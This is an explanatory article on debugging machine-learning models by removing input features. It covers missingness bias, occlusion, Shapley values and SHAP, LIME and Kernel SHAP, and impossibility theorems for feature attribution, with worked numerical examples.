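# Removing input features to debug machine-learning models: missingness in LIME, integrated gradients and related methods

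## Comparing a model's output with and without part of its input

A common way to debug a machine-learning model is to remove part of its input and see whether the output changes. For example, an image classifier might correctly label a photograph of an owner holding a dog as "dog". *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses this picture as its opening example. The classifier may have relied on the dog's head, its paws, or perhaps the person, since many photographs of dogs also contain people. One way to test whether the owner mattered is to cover the owner, run the classifier again, and compare the two outputs. If the label stays the same, the owner was not necessary for it. A changed label means the owner probably mattered, but covering part of the image can itself distort the output, an effect that Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

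Some model failures do not show up in a test of accuracy, because a model can reach the right answers by relying on the wrong part of the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a contrived example that uses altered images of handwritten digits. In each image, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer, from black for 0 up to white for 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly. Removing the corner patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on it, so the network's accuracy would have been a poor guide to how well it would classify ordinary digits.

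### What a classifier puts out

A classifier is a function that takes an input and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, is typical: a colour image passes through a series of layers and comes out as a list of probabilities, one for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Just before the end the network holds one unbounded number per class, the logit. A function known as softmax then turns the logits z into class probabilities p:

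p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

Whether a region of an image matters to a prediction depends on whether one compares logits, probabilities or labels. Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 3 to "dog", 1 to "cat" and 0 to "tennis ball". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. If covering a region raises only the "tennis ball" logit, from 0 to 2, the probability of "dog" falls to about 0.67, but its logit and the predicted label do not change.

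Many debugging tools also use the gradient of a class score, which is the list of the score's partial derivatives with respect to the input values. For an image, it shows how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The simplest way to display the gradient, as Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* explains, is to draw it directly as a heat map. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that gradients take one or a few passes through the network, whereas testing features by removal takes at least one pass per feature. But slightly darkening part of an image is different from removing it, and in lecture slides Lee (2022) cautions that the gradient measures sensitivity, which may have nothing to do with the effect of removal. Integrated gradients draws on both ideas by adding up gradients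 on the way from an empty input to the real one.

### Features, masks and the notation f(S)

A feature here is any part of an input that an analyst can keep or remove as a unit: a word, a pixel, a region of an image, or a column of a table such as a patient's age. The analyst chooses the unit. The owner in the photograph can count as one feature or as several thousand pixels, and the two choices lead to different experiments. A mask is a list with a 0 for each absent feature and a 1 for each present feature. Ablation means removing one or more features, and the replacement is whatever goes in their place, such as a black patch. A baseline is a whole reference input that stands for the absence of every feature, such as an entirely black image.

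Missingness is the absence of a feature from an input, which an analyst simulates to study a model. Such a study usually produces an attribution, a list of scores meant to measure how much each feature contributed to one output. In Sturmfels and colleagues' definition, a large positive score means that the feature strongly raised the output, a large negative score means that it strongly lowered the output, and a score near zero means that it had no influence.

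Write f(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then f(all) is the ordinary output, and the effect of removing feature i from the full input is

f(all) − f(all but i).

Most models can't compute f(S) directly, because they need a value for every feature. A convolutional network, for example, needs a value at every pixel, so it can't process a photograph with a hole in it. f(S) therefore needs a definition. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives two conditions for a proper one. When S contains all the features, f(S) must equal the model's own output. f(S) must also depend only on the features in S, so two inputs that agree on those features must give the same result even if they differ elsewhere. Replacing the owner's pixels with black meets both conditions. Blurring them fails the second, because a red coat and a blue coat still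 have different pixel values after blurring.

For example, suppose the photograph has two features, the dog and the owner, and f is the model's predicted probability of "dog".

| Features present | f(S) |
|---|---|
| dog and owner | 0.90 |
| dog only | 0.85 |
| owner only | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Removing the owner from the full picture lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and removing the dog lowers it by 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The bottom two rows show that when there is no dog in the picture, the owner raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.30. Somebody debugging the model would want to know this, but the first two comparisons alone suggest that the classifier works well.

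### Three choices behind every removal-based method

Covert and colleagues argue that a large family of explanation methods works by filling in all or part of such a table and then summarizing it. They call these methods removal-based explanations. A designer has to make three choices to specify one fully.

1. How to remove features. The options include setting them to zero or to a default such as grey, blurring them, averaging the output over values drawn from data, and training a separate model for every subset of features.
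2. Which output to watch. Most methods follow the model's prediction for one input, often the probability or logit of a single class. Others follow the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is given the true label, either for one input or across a whole data set.
3. How to summarise the results. With d features there are 2^d possible sets S, which for an image cut into 50 regions is more than a quadrillion. Nobody can read such a table, so each method reports either a score per feature or a short list of influential features.

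The last choice can change the scores even when the model's outputs are the same. In the example above, removing each feature alone from the full input gives the owner a score of 0.05, while adding each feature alone to an empty input, f({i}) − f(none), gives the owner 0.25. A third option, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, averages the change a feature makes when it joins a set of other features, over all such sets, with equal total weight on each set size. With two features, this is the mean of the removal and addition scores, 0.15 for the owner and 0.70 for the dog. These add up to 0.85, the whole difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty pictures. Single removals need only one ablated input per feature, while an exact Shapley value generally requires running the model on every subset of features.

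By their count 26 existing methods fit the scheme. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, tabulate all of them. Four recur in what follows:

| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction for one input | change when each region goes alone |
| LIME, for images | a default value such as grey | prediction for one input | weights of a simple additive model |
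| SHAP | average over values drawn from data | prediction for one input | Shapley values |
| Learned masks (Meaningful Perturbations) | blurring | prediction for one input | a small set of features whose removal makes the output low |

This breakdown shows similarities between methods with quite different reputations. Occlusion and LIME for images alter the picture in nearly the same way and differ mainly in what they do with the results. The three choices are also independent, so an analyst who distrusts grey patches can still use Shapley values with another way of removing features. Covert and colleagues compared more than 60 new combinations of these choices.

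The figure of 26 depends on where the boundary of the family is drawn. Covert and colleagues conclude that blurring does not fully remove features under their own definition of f(S), and neither does the version of LIME for tabular data, in which the replacement values depend on the values removed. They still count the methods that use these techniques. They leave out integrated gradients, which they group with methods that make infinitesimal changes to the input, while Jain and colleagues treat it as a standard example of a tool that depends on missingness, since it needs a baseline to stand for absent features. Other unifying schemes draw the boundary differently. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which eight methods, including occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients, all approximate the model near one input by a simpler function, and differ only in what counts as "near" and how they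 measure the error. Gevaert (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, keeps removal central and shows that every removal-based attribution method amounts to a way of dividing credit in a particular cooperative game.

### Early experiments and the word "missingness"

Covert and colleagues identify this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that respect.

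Zeiler and Fergus brought it to modern image networks in 2013, and their question was the one about the dog and its owner. Does a classifier locate the object, or does it get by on the surroundings? They moved a grey square across an image, and for each position of the square they recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure as a scan in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, so that the recorded changes form a heat map of importance. (Covert and colleagues file this under "zeros", which fits if the grey was near the average colour: Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the mean image from every input, so a zero in their network stands for an average pixel.)

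One of their three test images showed a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view, the label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the internal filter with the strongest response picked out the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel affected the classifier's output most. This is a good argument for testing by removal, because looking only at the strongest activity inside the network would have pointed to the wrong part of the car. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects, though three images are limited evidence for that claim.

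They also covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five frontal photographs of dogs and compared how this changed the network's internal features in each photograph. If the network represents left eyes similarly across photographs, the changes should be similar too. On a score where lower means more alike, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079 at the fifth layer, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. The gap had nearly closed by the seventh layer, and they suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

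According to the 2016 taxonomy, Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square in 2014 with a patch of random pixel values. For text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words instead. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, they scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. Some scores were negative, which means that the model did better without the word. This happened with "revelatory" in a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review's correct label was negative, and "revelatory" had pulled the model away from it. Li and colleagues recommended looking for such cases as a form of error analysis.

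These early papers used the terms "occluding" and "erasing". In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues made the word "missingness" central to the discussion and used game theory to explain why the idea is awkward. A cooperative game assigns a value to every coalition of players, and each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so absence has an exact meaning, whereas a neural network assigns a value only to complete inputs. Jain and colleagues adopted the term "missingness" from them.

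The analyst here knows the missing values and withholds them on purpose, whereas missing data in statistics are values that nobody recorded. Researchers also ablate a network's internal parts or retrain it without some of its training examples. Zhang and colleagues call these component attribution and data attribution, and distinguish them from the feature attribution described here.

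## What a change under removal shows about a model

When an analyst covers the owner in the dog photograph and the probability of "dog" falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, the natural conclusion is that the classifier hardly depends on the owner. That conclusion comes from an argument in three steps:

1. The ablated input differs from the original only in lacking the feature.
2. The output on the ablated input is what the model gives without the information in that feature.
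3. So the difference between the two outputs measures the model's dependence on the feature.

Each step can be false. The last step does not follow from the others alone, because it also assumes that one comparison is enough to measure dependence.

### How the argument can fail

Removing a feature often changes the input in other ways too. A black rectangle over the owner adds a colour and four straight edges that were not in the photograph. Deleting "not" from a review shortens it and moves every later word forward. Removal can also be incomplete. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in the picture.

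Removing a feature completely may still leave its information in the input. Suppose a table has one column for a patient's age and another for the year of birth. If the analyst blanks out the age column, the model can still get the age from the year of birth, so its output isn't the one it would give without information about age. The output may also change because the ablated input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because information was lost. Finally, the result depends on how the analyst defines f(S). Setting the column to zero, averaging over other patients' ages and retraining the model without the column can give three different numbers.

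Even when the removal is clean and the model handles the ablated input sensibly, the size of the change can mislead, because it depends on where the output started. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cat" a logit of 0. If removing a feature lowers the logit for "dog" from 10 to 7, the probability of "dog" falls by less than 0.001. If the logit instead falls from 1 to −2, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.12. A tiny change in probability can therefore accompany a substantial change inside the model. The change can also understate the model's dependence on a feature if other features supply the same evidence, or overstate it if other features work only in combination with the one removed.

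### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when everything else is removed. The owner is neither, but the dog comes close to being both. Removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.30, while removing everything else lowers it only to 0.85.

Both ideas have stricter definitions. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define them as probabilities over a collection of inputs, which an analyst might build by removing different features from one original:

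probability of sufficiency = P(output is y | the feature is present)

probability of necessity = P(the feature is present | output is y)

They compare these to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts y whenever the feature is present. They also set out Judea Pearl's causal definition, which is closer to the removal experiment. Pearl defines necessity as the probability that the outcome would have been different without the cause, given that both occurred. For a deterministic model and a fixed replacement, this probability is always 0 or 1, and the analyst can find it by running the model.

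Analysts usually start with an attribution that ranks the features, then test several features at once. Let T be the set of the k highest-ranked features.

- **Top-k ablation test.** Remove T, keep the rest, and record f(all) − f(all but T). A large change means that the features in T were jointly necessary for the output.
- **Keep-only test.** Keep T, remove the rest, and compare f(T) with f(all). If the two are close, the features in T are jointly sufficient.

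Researchers also use both tests to compare attribution methods with each other, which raises difficulties of its own.

Some methods, such as learned masks, search for the set directly instead of ranking features first. Covert and colleagues write the search for learned masks as choosing the set S that minimises f(all but S) + λ|S|, where |S| is the number of features in S and λ is the penalty per feature. The opposite search is for the smallest S with f(S) at or above some threshold. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats the two aims as parts of one problem.

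### Redundant features and features that work together

Removing one feature at a time fails in two simple cases. In the first, a model outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present, and 0 otherwise. A sentiment model might treat a review containing both "superb" and "brilliant" this way, since either word is enough to make the review positive. In the second, the model outputs 1 only if A and B are both present.

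| | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| f(A and B present) | 1 | 1 |
| f(only A), f(only B) | 1 | 0 |
| f(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| effect of adding A alone to an empty input | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the "or" model, each feature scores zero under single removal, even though together they account for the entire output. In the "and" model, each gets full credit, so the scores add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. Covert and colleagues warn about the "or" case in particular, because single removals can give near-zero scores to correlated features that are important as a group. Methods that search for a small sufficient set have a related problem, since they may report only A and leave the user unaware that B would also have been sufficient.

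The Shapley value avoids both totals, but it gives 0.5 to each feature in both models, so it can't show whether deleting one word would flip the label.

How often single removals give misleading scores depends on the model. Covert and colleagues trained a model to predict from twelve facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person they examined, the scores from single removals differed from both the Shapley values and the scores from single additions, possibly because the output had saturated. Across 256 people, though, the Shapley values were about as close to the single-removal scores as to the single-addition scores. The problem was therefore less severe in that data set than in the "or" and "and" models.

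### A worked example: "not bad film"

Suppose a model reads the review "not bad film" and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how positive it is. The word "film" never has any effect, so the model's outputs depend only on the other two words:

| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 |

Removing "bad" from the full review lowers the score by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Removing "not" lowers it by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both words therefore appear to support the positive score, "not" more than "bad".

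Another way to calculate a feature's Shapley value is to average the effect of adding it over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With d features there are d! orders, and

φ(i) = (1/d!) × sum over all orders of [f(features before i, plus i) − f(features before i)].

"Film" adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so only the order of the other two words matters.

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
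|---|---|---|
| "not" first, then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 |
| "bad" first, then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0 for "film". They add up to 0.3, the difference between the score for the full review (0.8) and the score with no words present (0.5).

So "bad" gets 0.4 from one method and 0 from the other, and both are correct. The 0.4 is how much lower the score would be if this review lacked the word "bad". The 0 is the word's share of the 0.3 by which the review outscores an empty one. The Shapley value divides that 0.3 among the words according to their average effect, and "bad" gets no share because it adds 0.4 when "not" is present and subtracts 0.4 when "not" is absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, argues that asking which of two attributions is correct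 is usually ill-posed, since the methods satisfy different formal requirements and a user has to choose between those requirements. That holds here because both methods start from the same four outputs. If the replacement for a missing word had distorted those outputs, both attributions could be wrong.

The most useful fact in the table for a developer is that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", and neither attribution shows this. Seeing it requires comparing all four outputs. The effect of "bad" is 0.4 with "not" present and −0.4 without it. The difference, 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8, measures how strongly the two words interact.

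The two tests also give odd results on this review. Both methods rank "not" first. Removing it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, but keeping it alone gives only 0.4, so "not" does well in the top-k ablation test and badly in the keep-only test. Removing both "not" and "bad" raises the score to 0.5, so removing both words changes the output less than removing "not" alone. For k = 2, a tie in the Shapley values creates a further problem, because "bad" and "film" both have a value of zero. If the analyst chooses "film", the kept words are "not film" and the score stays at 0.4.

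Watson and colleagues' probabilities separate the words more clearly. If all eight combinations of the three words are equally likely and a review counts as positive when it scores above 0.6, only the two combinations with both "not" and "bad" are positive. Each of these words then has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5, and the pair has 1 for both. "Film" has a sufficiency of 0.25, the same as the overall share of positive reviews, so its presence doesn't help predict whether a review is positive.

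### Shapley values and SHAP

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness result. *AttributionLab* (2023) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the outputs with all the features and with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
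- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Under the dummy property, a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero, but a zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. "Film" never changes the output and gets zero, but "bad" also gets zero even though it changes the output every time.

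SHAP, the version of the Shapley value that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces removed features with values drawn from data and averages over the draws. Its conditional version draws values that are plausible given the features still present. The marginal version, which is the default in the SHAP software, draws values without regard to those features.

The two versions can differ even on whether the model uses a feature. Suppose that half of all people have both A and B, the other half have neither, and a model's output is 1 for people with A and 0 for everyone else. For a person who has both, the marginal version gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0, which matches the model's formula. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, because knowing B is enough to infer A. Covert and colleagues accept that the conditional version can make features appear important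 when the model does not use them. They consider it useful for detecting hidden influences, such as bias linked to a sensitive attribute, but suggest other ways of removing features to users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

Exact Shapley values also require too much computation for large images and networks, according to *AttributionLab*. Software therefore samples the sets or orders of features, or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

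Watson and colleagues interpret the Shapley value as the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set of other features. They would rather report particular sufficient sets than an average over all of them, and they repeat Kumar and colleagues' complaint that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves. The "not bad film" example supports them, since a value of zero for "bad" could mean either that the word has no effect or that it has two strong, opposite effects.

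### What the comparison leaves open

A removal experiment measures a feature's effect on the model's output, not on the real-world outcome the model predicts. In the altered digit images, removing the bright corner patch changed the network's predictions, but the patch isn't what makes a handwritten digit a 9. Covert and colleagues also distinguish the causes of a prediction from the causes of the outcome itself, and note that the latter are hard to identify from observational data. If a hospital's model gives a lower risk score when an analyst removes a patient's medication from the record, that is no evidence that stopping the medication would lower the patient's risk.

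The result also applies only to the input tested. Removing "bad" from "not bad film" lowers the model's positive score by 0.4, but removing it from "bad film" raises the same model's score from 0.1 to 0.5.

A common way to generalise is to average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a whole data set. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners then discard the features with small averages. Averaging would help with "bad", because reviews like "bad film" would keep the average above zero despite the zero from "not bad film". But a feature that matters a great deal in a few rare cases can also have a small average, and those may be the cases of interest when debugging.

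### The impossibility theorem

Users often want to know something about the model that removing features doesn't test. A loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning a little more would help. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for a large class of methods, such an inference can be no better than random guessing. The class includes every complete and linear attribution method, such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

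For example, three models score loan applications by income alone. The applicant earns 60,000, and the baseline income is 40,000.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 55,000 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 (the applicant) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 65,000 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A complete method must give income a score of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in all three models. Yet earning 5,000 more would help the applicant under model 1, hurt them under model 2 and make no difference under model 3. If a model gave 0.5 at both 40,000 and 60,000 but rose steeply around 60,000, income would score zero even though a small raise would change the decision.

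No rule for reading the attribution can beat random guessing at telling models 1 and 2 apart, because their attributions are identical. If a rule outputs "more income helps" with probability p for both, it is right about model 1 with probability p and about model 2 with probability 1 − p. These always add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss. The general theorem sets the same limit on every rule that turns a complete and linear attribution into a yes-or-no verdict about the model's behaviour near an input. Adding features doesn't remove the problem. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature from its own function alone, and the same three curves can be among those functions.

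The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that agree at the input and the baseline but behave differently near the input. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) calls such classes "moderately rich" and notes that neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the region the user asks about. In the example, the applicant wants to know about incomes close to 60,000, but the baseline is 40,000.

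The theorem shows that SHAP can mislead users, but it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads them about every trained network. Some credit models are designed so that their output only rises or only falls as each feature increases, and that constraint would rule out model 2. The theorem also doesn't undermine the removal experiment itself, which gives the exact output at an income of 40,000 (0.20 in all three models). Users go wrong when they treat that output as information about an income of 65,000.

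Single removals are not complete, as the scores of 0.4 and 0.7 for "not bad film" show, so the theorem doesn't cover them. This helps little, because when there is only one feature, removing it gives exactly the same 0.60.

### Ways to respond

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the most direct response, which is to decide what question the attribution is meant to answer and then test it by running the model. For the applicant's question, an analyst needs only one extra run, with income set to 65,000. To find out whether small changes in income matter in general, the analyst can run the model on a sample of nearby incomes and compare the outputs. This approach takes a lot of computation when the question involves many features changing together, but for a specific question about a few features it takes less computation than a full attribution and is more reliable.

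Switching to another method with the same formal properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual requirements of completeness, linearity and sensitivity tend to produce similar attributions, and it proposes a different basis for attribution.

A better baseline can help with some questions. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers integrated gradients in medical settings, where the ideal baseline is a perfect counterfactual, meaning the input as it would have been if what is being studied were absent. If the model's gradients are bounded and do not change too abruptly, a baseline closer to that ideal has a lower upper bound on its attribution error, measured against the attribution from the perfect counterfactual. A closer baseline could still have a larger error in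 a particular case, and even the attribution from the perfect counterfactual would not answer the loan applicant's question.

Direct queries do not settle which features matter when developers may retrain the model. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of many models. The variance of the averages falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of models, and the two columns end up with equal scores, so the ranking is no longer complete.

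## How LIME fits a simple model to random ablations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores features by fitting a second model to the studied model's outputs on ablated inputs, whereas single removals and Shapley values apply a fixed formula to those outputs. It removes random combinations of features from one input, runs the studied model on each result, and fits a simple additive formula that predicts the outputs from the features present. This formula is called a surrogate model, and its weights serve as the attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for text and images. The method needs only the studied model's outputs, so it works for both neural networks and forests of decision trees.

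### The algorithm

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through six steps:

1. Choose the features. In a text these are the distinct words. In an image they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds.
2. Draw random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
3. Build the ablated inputs and run the model on them. A word with a 0 in the mask disappears from the text, and a superpixel with a 0 turns grey. The output of interest is usually the probability of one class.
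4. Weight each ablated input by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²). D is a distance, such as the cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width. The original itself has D = 0 and a weight of 1. The weight falls towards 0 as D grows, and it falls faster when σ is small.
5. Select K features with lasso, a regression that penalises the total absolute size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the formula one after another until there are K of them.
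6. Refit. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the features it selects, so LIME discards those values and fits the K features again by weighted least squares.

Together, the steps look for the surrogate g that minimises

sum over sampled masks z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is f(S) for the set S of features marked 1 in z, and π(z) is the closeness weight. The surrogate is usually g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, with one weight per feature and a constant. The sum measures how badly g imitates the model, counting errors near the original input most heavily. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a formula with at most K features and to infinity for a longer one, because an explanation with hundreds of weights is hard to read. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they approximate the choice with lasso.

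Later implementations changed several of these steps. By default, LIME's software for images and for tables uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and leaves every feature in the formula (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*; Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). Jain and colleagues also used ridge regression, with no lasso step, and fitted it to the logit of the predicted class instead of its probability.

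| Version | Features | Ablated inputs | Replacement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | words or superpixels | 15,000 in the text experiments | nothing for words, grey for superpixels | lasso, then least squares |
| Image software | superpixels | 1,000 | the superpixel's mean colour | ridge |
| Table software | whether a column's value lies in a certain range | 5,000 | a value from a randomly chosen range | ridge |
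| Jain and colleagues | square patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 1,000 | one colour, or nothing for networks that accept incomplete images | ridge |

Two people who report "LIME scores" for the same prediction may therefore have run rather different procedures. The choices in the table's other columns matter more than the ridge penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg found virtually no difference between ridge regression and ordinary least squares when the penalty was at its default strength and there were thousands of samples.

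### Fitting "not bad film"

The review "not bad film" has only eight masks, so an analyst can run the model on all of them instead of sampling. Suppose first that all eight have the same weight. The masks are balanced, meaning that each word is present equally often with and without the others. In that case the least-squares weight of a word is simply the average effect of adding it. Here are the averages, using the effects calculated earlier, first with the other word present and then without it:

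"not": 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.3

"bad": 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

"Film" gets 0, and the constant is 0.3. These are the Shapley values from before.

Now suppose that each removed word multiplies a sample's weight by 0.25. (If D² is the number of removed words, a kernel width of about 0.85 does this.) Samples that contain the other word then count four times as much as samples without it, so the two effects get shares of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of one half each:

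"not": 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.54

"bad": 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.24

The word "bad" has gone from irrelevant to fairly important, although the model and its outputs are the same as before. Other factors give other answers:

| Factor per removed word | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all masks equal) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| close to 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

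In the last row, only the full review and the reviews with one word missing still affect the fit, and LIME reproduces the single-removal scores of 0.7 and 0.4. LIME thus measures each word's effect in this particular review when the kernel is narrow, and its average effect across all the fragments of the review when the kernel is wide. The table software's default formula gives a factor of 0.80 for three features. With d features, the formula multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(1.5d)) for each change, so a sample in which every feature has changed still has a weight of 0.51.

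An additive formula also can't express that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". That interaction has to show up as error:

| Words present | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

With equal weights, every prediction is off by 0.2, and the surrogate accounts for only 36% of the variation in the model's output. The narrower kernel raises this to 77% of the weighted variation, because the surrogate then fits the full review closely and the empty one poorly, predicting a slightly negative score for it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail when the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user.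 For this review, a user who saw a fit of 36% would know that the weights of 0.3 and 0 leave out most of what the model does.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem like LIME's. According to Garreau and von Luxburg in *Looking Deeper*, it differs from LIME mainly in that it chooses sample weights that make the fit approach the Shapley values, and it doesn't divide the columns of a table into ranges.

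For a three-word review, the Kernel SHAP weights force the surrogate to be exact for the full and the empty review and count the other six masks equally. The constant must then be 0.5, and the three word weights must add up to 0.3. Under that constraint, the sum of squared errors is smallest when the weight of "not" is 0.3, halfway between −0.1, its effect when added to an empty review, and 0.7, its effect when removed from the full one. For "bad" the two effects are −0.4 and 0.4, so its weight is 0. The resulting surrogate predicts 0.8 for "not" alone, where the model gives 0.4.

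LIME with equal weights matched the Shapley values here only because at most two words matter. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, but LIME with equal weights gives each of them 1/4. Kernel SHAP also has the practical advantage of estimating all the Shapley values in a single regression, whereas basic Shapley sampling handles each feature separately, averaging the effect of adding it to random sets of the others (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*).

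### The original experiments

To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models whose important features they already knew. They trained readable classifiers, namely sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and limited each classifier to at most ten words for any review. LIME then listed ten words for each test review. On average, its lists contained more than 90% of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one, did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect, as in the "or" model.

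The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so LIME could get a perfect score on a classifier that used six words even if its list included four irrelevant ones. These classifiers also treat a review as an unordered collection of words, so removing a word still leaves an ordinary input, which is less true of covering parts of a photograph with grey patches.

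In a second test, LIME exposed a flaw that held-out accuracy did not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers also collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%, barely better than guessing. A version trained with many such words manually removed got 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

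Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without training in machine learning could tell the two classifiers apart. They showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers for six documents, with six words per explanation, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each way of producing the explanations. Most chose correctly, and they did better with LIME than with the greedy method, though the greedy explanations also worked well. The choice of documents also made a large difference. Random documents helped less than documents chosen by SP-LIME, which repeatedly adds the document whose explanation covers the most important words not yet shown.

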